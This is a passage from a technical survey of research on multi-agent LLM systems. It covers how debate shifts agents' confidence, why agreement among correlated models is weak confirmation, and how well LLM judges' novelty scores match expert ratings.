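Agents in a debate exchange both reasons and scores, so it is hard to tell which of these changes their confidence. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) isolated the effect of scores by removing the reasons. He gave a model a chat history in which it appeared to have stated its confidence in a claim, such as 35%. A message then reported another participant's estimate, such as 80%, and the model gave an updated figure. He tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on 15 true claims, 15 popular myths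 and 15 unsettled questions. To avoid random variation, he computed each estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to all possible two-digit answers.

The influence of the other participant is:

weight = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (other's estimate − old estimate)

A model that moves from 35% to 53% after seeing another participant's estimate of 80% gives that estimate a weight of 0.4. Averaging always gives a weight between 0 and 1, but 22% to 68% of new estimates, depending on the model, fell outside the range between the two old ones. When the two participants' estimates differed by at least 30 points, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the other participant's estimate.

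Dhayalkar also compared each pair's average estimate before and after the two agents exchanged estimates. With the smallest Qwen model, the average rose by 23 points on true claims and 25 points on myths, so the exchange made the model more likely to accept a claim whether or not it was true. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 19 points on true claims and fell by 9 on myths, so the exchange improved the estimates for both.

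A small bias can add up over many exchanges. If each exchange raises the group's average by *b*, then after *T* exchanges it is:

average after *T* exchanges = starting average + *T* × *b*, up to a maximum of 100%

With an upward bias of 2 percentage points per exchange, a group that starts at 30% confidence reaches 90% after 30 exchanges, even with no new evidence about the claim. Dhayalkar tested groups of 12 real agents over eight rounds, and simulated groups of 10,000 using the updates he had measured. On false claims, the real groups' average confidence ended at 73% with Qwen2.5-7B, 79% with Gemma-3-4B and 14% with Llama. In the simulations, groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims, while groups based on the other four rejected them. Changing which agents could talk to each other made almost no difference.

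The group tests used only two myths, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains. Across all 15 myths, single exchanges slightly lowered the estimates of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, so their groups might well have rejected other myths. The results also may not hold for larger models. In the tests of wording with Qwen2.5-3B, the simulated groups' average final estimate was 30% when the messages expressed certainty and 61% when they expressed doubt, although the numbers in the messages were the same. More generally, a score reported after discussion may depend on how the agents phrase their messages.

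### Confidence in a plan

Research agents also have to judge plans before there is any answer to check. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where an agent is too confident that a plan can reach its goal. For example, a planner might try to establish whether drug D blocks protein P by searching review articles. Every search returns relevant pages, but none contains a measurement. Because no step produces an error, the system may go on searching with the same confidence.

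The system has three agents: a planner that stores failed steps, a diagnoser that stores successful ones, and an executor that stores both. All three rate each candidate plan from 1 to 5 for feasibility. When the system chose the plan with the highest average rating, it correctly answered 50.7% of the questions in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts. When it used a rule that compares the agents' perspectives instead, it answered 61.0% correctly. The rule's gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, and averaging did slightly better on a fourth.

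Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to choosing plans whose ratings stay stable across agents, but their formula favours plans that agents rate higher than they expect others to. Each agent rates a plan and predicts the ratings the others would give, and the plan's score is the average across agents of log(own rating) − log(predicted rating). A plan that every agent rates 4 and expects the others to rate 4 scores 0. A plan that every agent rates 4 but expects the others to rate 3 scores 0.29, so it would be chosen over the first.

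The rule also needs a second component, which records past disagreements about plans and uses them to constrain later plans. Without it, accuracy on HotpotQA was 49.0%, slightly below the 51.3% of a version with neither component. The main results give some reason to distrust an average of several agents' confidence in a plan. They don't show how overconfident the agents were, because they measure task success and don't compare feasibility ratings with how often plans worked.

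### When a rise in confidence is warranted

Discussion can also correct errors, and the results from Pitre and colleagues support this. On the six datasets without programming, the majority answer was wrong in the first round in 61% of runs, and a third of those runs ended with the right answer. The majority was right in the other 39%, and 9% of those runs ended with a wrong answer. The share of correct answers therefore rose from 39% to 56%. Much of this gain came from the medical questions, where agents often gave no answer, so many first-round answers may have been missing rather than wrong. On the ethics questions, discussion corrected the majority answer in 3% of runs and made a correct one wrong in 12%.

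If discussion makes answers more accurate, some rise in confidence is justified. But agents that start out overconfident may already be more confident than their improved accuracy justifies. Here, first-round confidence averaged about 79% and 88%, well above the 56% of runs that ended with the right answer. To the extent that these figures cover the same runs, the accuracy reached after discussion didn't justify any further rise in average confidence. The model of debate that Zhu and colleagues start from gives even less reason for a rise, because agents that weigh all answers equally are, on average, no more likely to be right after talking.

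Changes made during debate are also more likely to be corrections when the first answer was uncertain. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes agents that debate how the parts of an argument are related. Debating every case changed 249 predictions for the better and 236 for the worse. When the first answer had a confidence margin below 0.6, debate improved 54 predictions and worsened 41. When the margin was above 0.8, 62% of the changes were for the worse. A group should therefore have a specific reason for abandoning a confident first answer.

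*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compares models' forecasts before and after deliberation and finds no systematic change in their calibration. Forecasts matched outcomes most closely when copies of one model had each received different information, although this comes from inspecting the calibration curves by eye.

How much an agent's confidence in a claim should rise depends on what new information the discussion added. Suppose an agent gives the claim that drug D blocks protein P a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Another agent then finds a binding experiment whose result is four times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 6 to 1, and the probability about 86%. If a third agent cites the same experiment in different words, the probability should stay at 86%. An agent that counts the experiment again would multiply the odds by another four and reach 96%. Ji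 found that second-round arguments were usually very close in meaning to what the agents had read in the first round, so this kind of repetition is a real risk.

The new material can be a document or anything else that an agent or a reader can check without relying on the confidence of whoever offered it. For example, an agent may point out that another has divided where it should have multiplied, and anyone can redo the calculation. Another agent's bare statement that it is 90% sure could also be evidence if that agent had a good record, but it deserves less weight when the agents share the same training and sources.

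Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. A rise in confidence after an agent retrieves a relevant passage is therefore better supported than the same rise after four more agents join.

A system could show this by reporting its confidence before and after discussion, and what caused the change. In the example, it would report 60%, then 86%, and list the binding experiment as the reason for the increase. If the score had risen to 86% without any new experiment, passage or corrected step, a reader would have no good reason to prefer it to the original 60%. Any recalibration of the later score would also have to use post-discussion scores, because a correction fitted to first-round scores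 would not remove whatever the discussion had added.

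## Whether agreement among agents is independent confirmation

Many systems report an agreement score as their confidence in a claim. This treats the agents like witnesses. Ten people's accounts of an accident are much more convincing than one person's if each of them saw it, but not if they all read about it in the same newspaper.

Agreement among three agents is stronger evidence if they are independent than if they always give the same verdict. Suppose each agent endorses 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, so one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. The agents are independent if, among true claims, one agent's verdict gives no information about the others', and the same holds among false claims. In that case, all three endorse 0.75³ (42%) of true claims and 0.25³ (1.6%) of false ones, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 27. A reader who started at even odds would become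 96% confident that the claim is true. If the agents always give the same verdict, they jointly endorse 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones. The ratio is still 3, and the reader should be only 75% confident.

Real agents fall in between, depending mostly on how often they all endorse the same false claim. If they unanimously endorsed 10% of false claims instead of 1.6%, and 50% of true claims, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 5.

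### How many agents a panel is worth

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts a number of correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the errors of any two agents have correlation r, then N agents count as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent agents. Ten agents with r = 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r, so at this correlation no number of agents counts as more than 2.

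The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance v, the average of N independent errors has variance v ÷ N. Correlation r between the agents' errors raises this to v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N, which equals the variance of an average over the effective number of independent agents. The calculation assumes that all agents have the same error variance, every pair is equally correlated and every agent has equal weight. It also leaves out any bias the agents share. If they all overestimate by 20%, their average will too, however many agents there are.

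The formula also doesn't give the likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote. Suppose ten agents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, repeat a single opinion on half of all claims and judge independently on the other half. Any two agents' verdicts then have a correlation of 0.5 among true claims and among false ones, so the formula counts the ten agents as 1.8. All ten endorse 40% of the true claims and 12.5% of the false ones, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, hardly more than one agent's. Raising 3 to the power of 1.8 would overstate it as about 7.

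Three papers have estimated the effective number for panels of LLM judges. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) labelled 1,000 items, those in *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data for online shops, and those in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) chose the better of two answers. The correlation in the last row follows from that paper's effective number.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
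|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

All nine judges in the first panel were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members. Its judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found less benefit from adding families, since neither model family nor prompt style nor training seed accounted for the shared errors.

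### Why models make the same mistakes

The same questions may be hard for different agents, and the agents may choose the same wrong answer when they fail. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) bases its mathematical model of agreement on these two effects.

The second effect is large, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly at random would choose the same option a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

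Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. According to their regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the Helm questions they both got wrong. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be 74%.

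Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging in their outputs, but the regression can't show why. One possibility is that accurate models miss only the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Another is that some answer keys are wrong. Accurate models would then agree on answers that the key marks wrong, and their agreement would be evidence that those answers are correct.

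The same pattern affects a critic or judge that checks another agent's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. A judge's approval is therefore weakest as confirmation when the judge would have made the same mistake.

### A vote of fifteen models

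In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

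The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, which beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost 10 points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote lost to Gemini partly because the weakest model, at 57.7%, counted as much as the strongest. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is very weak evidence of what the models know, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7%. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless say that the models collectively "know" the answer, and attribute the gap between 84.3% and 98.4% to correlated errors.

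Some of the shared errors arose because all the models lacked the necessary information, which voting could not supply. Several of the hardest questions concerned a document that the models didn't have, or a court ruling more recent than their training data.

### What agreement is still worth

Missing information was also a problem in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). A prediction market takes bets on future events, and someone must later decide whether each event happened. Kota had three models from different developers decide this for 1,189 questions, using the same retrieved documents. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index had gone above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It had, but the ten documents were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered no.

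Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so by the formula the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The table compares the results with those of three independent models that are each 82% accurate. The 91% is Kota's figure, and the two figures below it follow from the same assumption.

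| | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote correct | 82.9% | 91% |
| Correct when all three agree | 88.3% | 99% |
| Correct when the vote is two to one | 57.8% | 82% |

About 12% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with the 1% expected if agreement were independent confirmation. Agreement still helps to sort the answers, since unanimous ones were right far more often than split ones. All three models agreed on 88% of the questions that the vote got right and 56% of those it got wrong, which gives unanimity a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with about 9 for independent models.

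Combining agreement with stated confidence worked much better. The models were unanimous and had above-median average confidence on 47% of the questions, and they answered 97.9% of those correctly. In the published figures, confidence appears to predict accuracy better than agreement does, although Kota calls agreement the strongest single predictor. Splitting the questions at the median confidence gives an AUROC of 0.71, and splitting them by agreement gives 0.66.

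### Independent samples with the same error

Agents can pass a reasonable test of independence and still fail to confirm each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič showed this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities like the number of piano tuners in Chicago. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 open-weight models and measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer of 10 million when the truth is 100,000 is off by two.

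They divided each error into two parts:

error of one answer = the model's average error on that question + the deviation of this answer from that average

The second parts were essentially uncorrelated between agents in a team, so the agents were independent in that sense. But the first part, which all the agents in a team shared, made up 91% of the variance. By the formula, thirty agents were therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging does not remove a shared error. If a model's answers to a question cluster around 10 million, averaging thirty of them gives a more precise estimate of 10 million, whether or not that is the true value. Using a team of thirty instead of a single agent reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

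Discussion made the agents' answers converge but left their shared error unchanged, so a reader who took the narrower spread as growing certainty would be misled. The problem extends beyond estimates. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

Using different models helped a little. Teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off, so frontier models may do better.

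### When right answers disagree

Agreement can also understate how likely an answer is to be right. Huang and colleagues found that correct answers get low vote shares when the wrong answers scatter. The problem is worse when a question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked 20 times for the active ingredient in Tylenol and says acetaminophen 18 times, for an agreement score of 0.9. When asked for a headache drug available without prescription, the model says acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. It is again right 18 times out of 20, but acetaminophen now gets a score of 0.3.

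Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose with the number of correct answers while the agreement score fell:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Average agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

The score fell by 15 points for this model and by 6 for its 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model could give more of the correct answers, so it alternated among more of them. The AUROC also fell, from 0.80 on questions with one correct answer to 0.75 on a mixture of all four kinds of question.

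Wang and colleagues propose summing the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, so that two correct answers no longer compete. This raised the AUROC on the mixture to only 0.77. But the sum also includes the probabilities of wrong answers, so a model that splits its probability between two plausible wrong answers could also get a high score.

Research questions usually have many acceptable answers. If ten agents each propose a different drug for leukaemia, every proposal has an agreement score of 0.1, though several of the drugs might work. If eight of the ten instead propose the same drug, it may be the most promising candidate, or just the one that appears most often in the papers the models learned from. The agreement score does not measure the chance that a drug works in either case.

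A system can ask all its agents whether one fixed claim is true, such as "drug D blocks protein P", so that correct agents don't disagree by giving different right answers. But any two mistaken agents will then agree, because there is only one wrong answer. Agreement on a specific result is stronger evidence. If two agents separately calculate the same four-digit binding constant, they are unlikely to have reached it through unrelated mistakes, though they could have used the same wrong equation.

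Agents that name the same drug may disagree about its mechanism. Separate agreement scores for the drug and the mechanism would show this disagreement, which a single score would hide.

### When pooling helps

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open-weight models in groups of up to 30 agents and found that how much a group gains depends on the task. They use the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group work. In a disjunctive task, such as a mathematics problem, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others recognise it. In a compensatory task, such as a Fermi problem, the group averages its members' estimates and relies on their errors cancelling out.

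On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent got 34.3% right, and at least one of thirty agents was right on 54.4%. Voting closed almost none of that gap, and going from two agents to thirty added 0.3 points, because a vote among copies of one model converges on the model's most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer will sometimes win a vote among three agents but almost never a vote among a thousand.

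Fortuna and Bertalanič derive an upper limit on what voting can change when each answer is simply right or wrong:

largest change in accuracy = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Here p is the accuracy of one agent, and r is the correlation between agents in whether they are right. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.8, voting can change accuracy by at most 9.6 points, however many agents vote. The measured gains averaged 11% to 21% of the limit.

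Voting worked better for the two models that reasoned before answering. Their r was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others, and a vote of thirty agents scored 7.2 points higher than a single agent for one model and 2.8 points higher for the other. Reasoning seems to have made the agents' wrong answers differ more while their right answers still matched. Making the answers more random didn't have this effect. In one model it lowered the correlation, but the additional answers were mostly wrong and the vote was no more accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) likewise defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates.

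When agents read each other's work and revised their answers, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9% in groups of five, but accuracy on Fermi problems changed by less than one point. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute the difference to the lack of verifiable steps in an estimate. An agent can redo a peer's multiplication, but it cannot similarly check a guess about the number of piano tuners.

The explanation is plausible, but much of the gain on GSM8K may have come from letting agents reason before giving their revised answers. The prompt made them answer before explaining, so revising was their first chance to do this. The gain was 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 with 29, while a single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4. The experiment had no group that revised without peers, so it can't show how much the peers contributed.

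Mixing models helped more on estimates than on questions with one right answer. On the Fermi problems, a mixed group of five small models from different developers had 26% less error than its average member and also beat its best member. The other Fermi paper, which used a different set of models and prompts, reported a worse result. On the disjunctive tasks, the best mixed group got 83.2% right by voting, while its strongest member alone got 86.8%.

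A second model can also help without voting. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs one model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the wording is under that model. On three benchmarks, this predicted correctness better than the answering model's own uncertainty did. Two models that share many errors can still differ enough for one to be a useful check on the other.

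When agents agree on a research claim, the evidence each one used can matter more than which model it runs on. Suppose one agent concludes from a binding measurement that drug D blocks protein P, and another reaches the same conclusion from a separate experiment in which cells lacking the protein stopped responding to the drug. If someone has checked that both agents read their papers correctly, a reader can come close to multiplying the two experiments' likelihood ratios, even if both agents run on the same model.

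## Whether novelty scores match the judgement of experts

Most studies that check novelty scores compare them with expert ratings. Experts often disagree about novelty, which limits how well any score can match their ratings.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured disagreement between reviewers using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When two reviewers compared the same two submissions, they preferred the same one 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This measures agreement about preference, which isn't quite the same as agreement about novelty.

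Experts seem to agree no better on novelty itself. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which involved more than 100 natural language processing researchers, experts rated the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 10. Some ideas came from people and some from a language model. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) reanalysed 98 of those ideas in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*. When scores above 5 were counted as "novel", two reviewers of the same idea agreed only 57% of the time, and their scores differed by 1.73 points on average. Si and colleagues also found that language models were unreliable judges of such ideas.

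The 61% figure implies a ceiling. For any two submissions, the best possible judge would name the one that most reviewers prefer. If a fraction q of reviewers prefer it, the judge matches a randomly chosen reviewer with probability q, and two reviewers match each other with this probability:

agreement between two reviewers = q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.61 when q is about 0.73, or lower on average if q varies from pair to pair. No score could match a single reviewer more than about 73% of the time. The same calculation gives a limit of 69% for the novelty verdicts on Si's ideas. A score that simply follows the majority view can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other.

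Clearer instructions may slightly reduce disagreement between experts. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), two experts sorted 51 ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.68 in a second round, when they used only two categories and judged each idea solely against a fixed set of papers. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper.

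### Thousands of scientists and a few judges

The largest comparison of LLM judges with experts is also by Bao and colleagues. They invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses based on their own papers. A language model extracted each paper's research question and background, and 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the paper's own. Each researcher received five of these and rated each for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and rated their own willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

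Three LLM judges then rated the hypotheses with the same instructions and scale. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension, so each judge's scores accounted for at most 12% of the variation in those ratings. The judges placed most hypotheses in the upper middle of the 1–9 scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged them to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their scores rose by only 0.33 points.

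A judge that uses a narrow range could still put hypotheses in the right order. Bao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, where the same scientist had rated the two hypotheses in each pair differently. Every existing method was near chance on novelty, including measures of word overlap and of distance in meaning from the background text. The best of three general models trained to predict human preferences picked the more novel hypothesis 49% of the time, and the judge that could search the web did so 43% of the time. That judge often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score, and a tie can't match the scientist's preference, so the 43% probably doesn't mean that it ranked them backwards.

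Bao and colleagues got much better results by training an open model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of hypotheses that the scientists had rated, giving more weight to pairs whose ratings were far apart. On new pairs, it picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. The ratings therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn, and noise in them isn't the only reason the untrained judges did poorly. Nobody measured how well two scientists would agree on these hypotheses. Bao and colleagues point out that both figures exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers were comparing whole papers.

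The scientists also knew their own ideas, which the judges usually didn't, and they rated a hypothesis as less novel the more it resembled those ideas. This is reasonable, since they had already thought of something similar. When Bao and colleagues gave the judges the scientist's ideas, agreement with the scientists improved in most settings, but it got worse on novelty for the judge with web search.

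The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research agent built on o4-mini, all from 2025. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark described next gives only limited support for that.

### Scores that crowd the middle

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a benchmark called RINoBench from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They averaged the reviewers' novelty ratings for each paper and converted the average to a level from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They dropped nearly half of the papers because their reviewers' ratings differed by more than one point, so the remaining expert ratings are unusually consistent. After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained. The model being tested reads a summary of each idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then chooses a novelty level and explains its choice.

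The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five levels, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 score for a level combines the share of ideas the model assigned to that level that belong there with the share of ideas belonging there that the model found. GPT-5 scored 17.2, the highest of the seven models. The last three rows of the table, which are not from the study, show how simple rules would score on the same 277 test ideas.

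| | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Average error in levels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Always answer 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Toss a coin between 3 and 4 | 15.1 | 0.95 |
| Guess each level as often as it occurs | 20.0 | 1.20 |

The models placed most ideas at novelty level 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any idea at level 1. GPT-5 did only slightly better than guessing at random between 3 and 4. Always answering 3 would have produced a lower average error than the models did, although Schopf and Färber describe these errors as relatively low. Neither measure shows directly whether the models rank ideas correctly.

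The models' explanations looked much better than their verdicts. GPT-5's explanations contained about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. However, this measure doesn't penalise long lists. For every point the reviewers made about existing work, GPT-5 added 1.2 points that they had not made, though these were grounded in the related papers. An explanation that lists every similarity and difference will include most of what a reviewer said, no matter which ones the reviewer considered decisive.

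Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, explain the gap differently, arguing that models judge an idea's novelty fairly accurately while reasoning, but then answer with a safe middle score. They first tested six other models, and the best macro-F1 was 17.1. Two of the six, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, had average errors of about 0.8, slightly better than always answering 3, so there may have been some progress since GPT-5.

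In their method, the model first reads descriptions of the five levels, without numbers, and reasons about the idea. At the end of the reasoning, a probe predicts the idea's level. The probe is like the one Ghosh and colleagues used on confidence, but it was trained on 1,104 ideas with known levels. The system then inserts the description of the predicted level into the model's text, and the model writes a justification for it.

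On nine open models, this gave a macro-F1 between 20.0 and 25.2, on average 22% (about four points) higher than the best competing method for each model. The models also chose the extreme levels more often, but the Qwen3 models still never identified an idea at level 1.

The evidence that models encode more about novelty than their scores show is weaker than these gains suggest. The probe averaged 22.3, while guessing levels at random, in proportion to how often each occurs, would score 20.0. When Schopf and colleagues placed the probe at the first word of the reasoning, it averaged 20.0, and three quarters of the way through it averaged 19.0. If information about novelty built up steadily during the reasoning, the probe's score should have risen before the end. They also compared these positions on the test ideas, so choosing the best position probably makes the method look a little better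 than it is.

### Judges and experts on opposite sides

The scores in these studies were mostly uninformative. In a study of research questions, the LLM judges also tended to make the opposite choice from the human experts. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two LLM judges and two human experts then decided which was less obvious, GPT-5.5's best question or the paper's own.

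| Evaluator | Preferred the generated question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Part of the judges' preference may come from the format, which compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from the paper. If a judge's scores were random and never tied, the best of five would win five times out of six (83%), close to Gemini's 82%. The experts, though, preferred the paper's question even to the best of the five.

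Recalibration could remove a steady preference for generated questions. The more serious problem is that the judges agreed with the experts barely more often than expected by chance. Expert 1 and Gemini gave the same verdict in 22% of cases, but chance would have produced 19%, given how often each chose each option. For all four pairings of an expert with a judge, agreement was 2 to 4 percentage points above chance. The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, 11 points above chance, which is not high either. With 50 cases these margins are rough, but they give no sign that a judge could tell which generated questions an expert would prefer.

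The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. Textual similarity scores did not reflect this, because the papers' own questions were closer to the earlier work in wording and meaning than the generated ones were. But when Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, from 0 to 3, the papers' questions averaged 0.47 and the generated ones averaged 1.00 to 1.55, depending on the model that wrote them, even though they counted only the least narrow of each model's five questions. An LLM judge may therefore detect a specific weakness when asked to look for it, even if its overall novelty score doesn't reflect that weakness.

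### Studies in which the machine matched the experts

Three studies report much better agreement. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to assess the novelty of conference submissions. It collects the papers a submission cites, searches for others it doesn't cite, and keeps the 20 most relevant. GPT-4.1 then compares each claimed contribution with this earlier work, checks the authors' account of how their work differs, and writes a paragraph with a verdict. On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the verdict agreed with a human reviewer's 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time. The system's verdict was more favourable than the reviewer's in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%.

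If the verdicts were simply yes or no, the calculation at the start of this section would limit any judge to about 75.3% agreement with reviewers who agree with each other 62.8% of the time. The system would then be performing as well as possible, so the test may have been too easy. Afzal and colleagues studied the reviews of the same 182 papers when they wrote the system's instructions. Those instructions produced most of the improvement, raising agreement from 24.7% with a simple prompt to 71.5% before the last two refinements. The same model, GPT-4.1, rewrote the human reviews into the reference texts, produced the assessments and judged whether the two matched.

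In a smaller check, three doctoral students compared the system's assessments with those of human reviewers. They preferred the system's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie. This suggests the assessments are useful to read, but it doesn't test whether the 75.3% figure would hold on new papers.

Shahid and colleagues gave GPT-4o a more precise definition of novelty. An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combines these in a new way or applies them to a new field. They also gave the model 15 ideas already labelled by experts and the ten most relevant papers for each new idea. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.59, not far below the 0.68 between the experts themselves.

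This is encouraging, but the test had only 32 ideas. The system was right on 26 of them, and the novelty prompt from Si's study was right on 25 with the same model and the same papers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Si's prompt was right on only 18, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice between these two prompts. Shahid and colleagues also left out ideas the experts disagreed on, and the same two experts labelled both the examples and the test ideas. The system may have learned how those two people apply the definition, which would make its scores less useful to anyone else.

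In the third study, Shen and colleagues used a novelty scorer to test a method of finding solutions by analogy. Their scorer searches for related papers, keeps the ten closest, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the idea from 1 to 10. On the 98 ideas from Si's study, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the average of the experts' ratings and 0.36 with their median. The scores differed from an individual expert's rating by 1.70 points on average, about as much as two experts' ratings differed from each other (1.73 points).

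The second result is weaker than it sounds. If ratings follow a bell curve and two experts' ratings correlate at less than 0.5, a scorer that gave every idea the average rating would be closer to an individual expert than another expert would be. The ratings of Si's experts probably correlate at less than 0.5, since the experts agreed on whether an idea was novel only 57% of the time. The rank correlations are better evidence, because giving every idea the same score can't produce them.

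### Why the results differ

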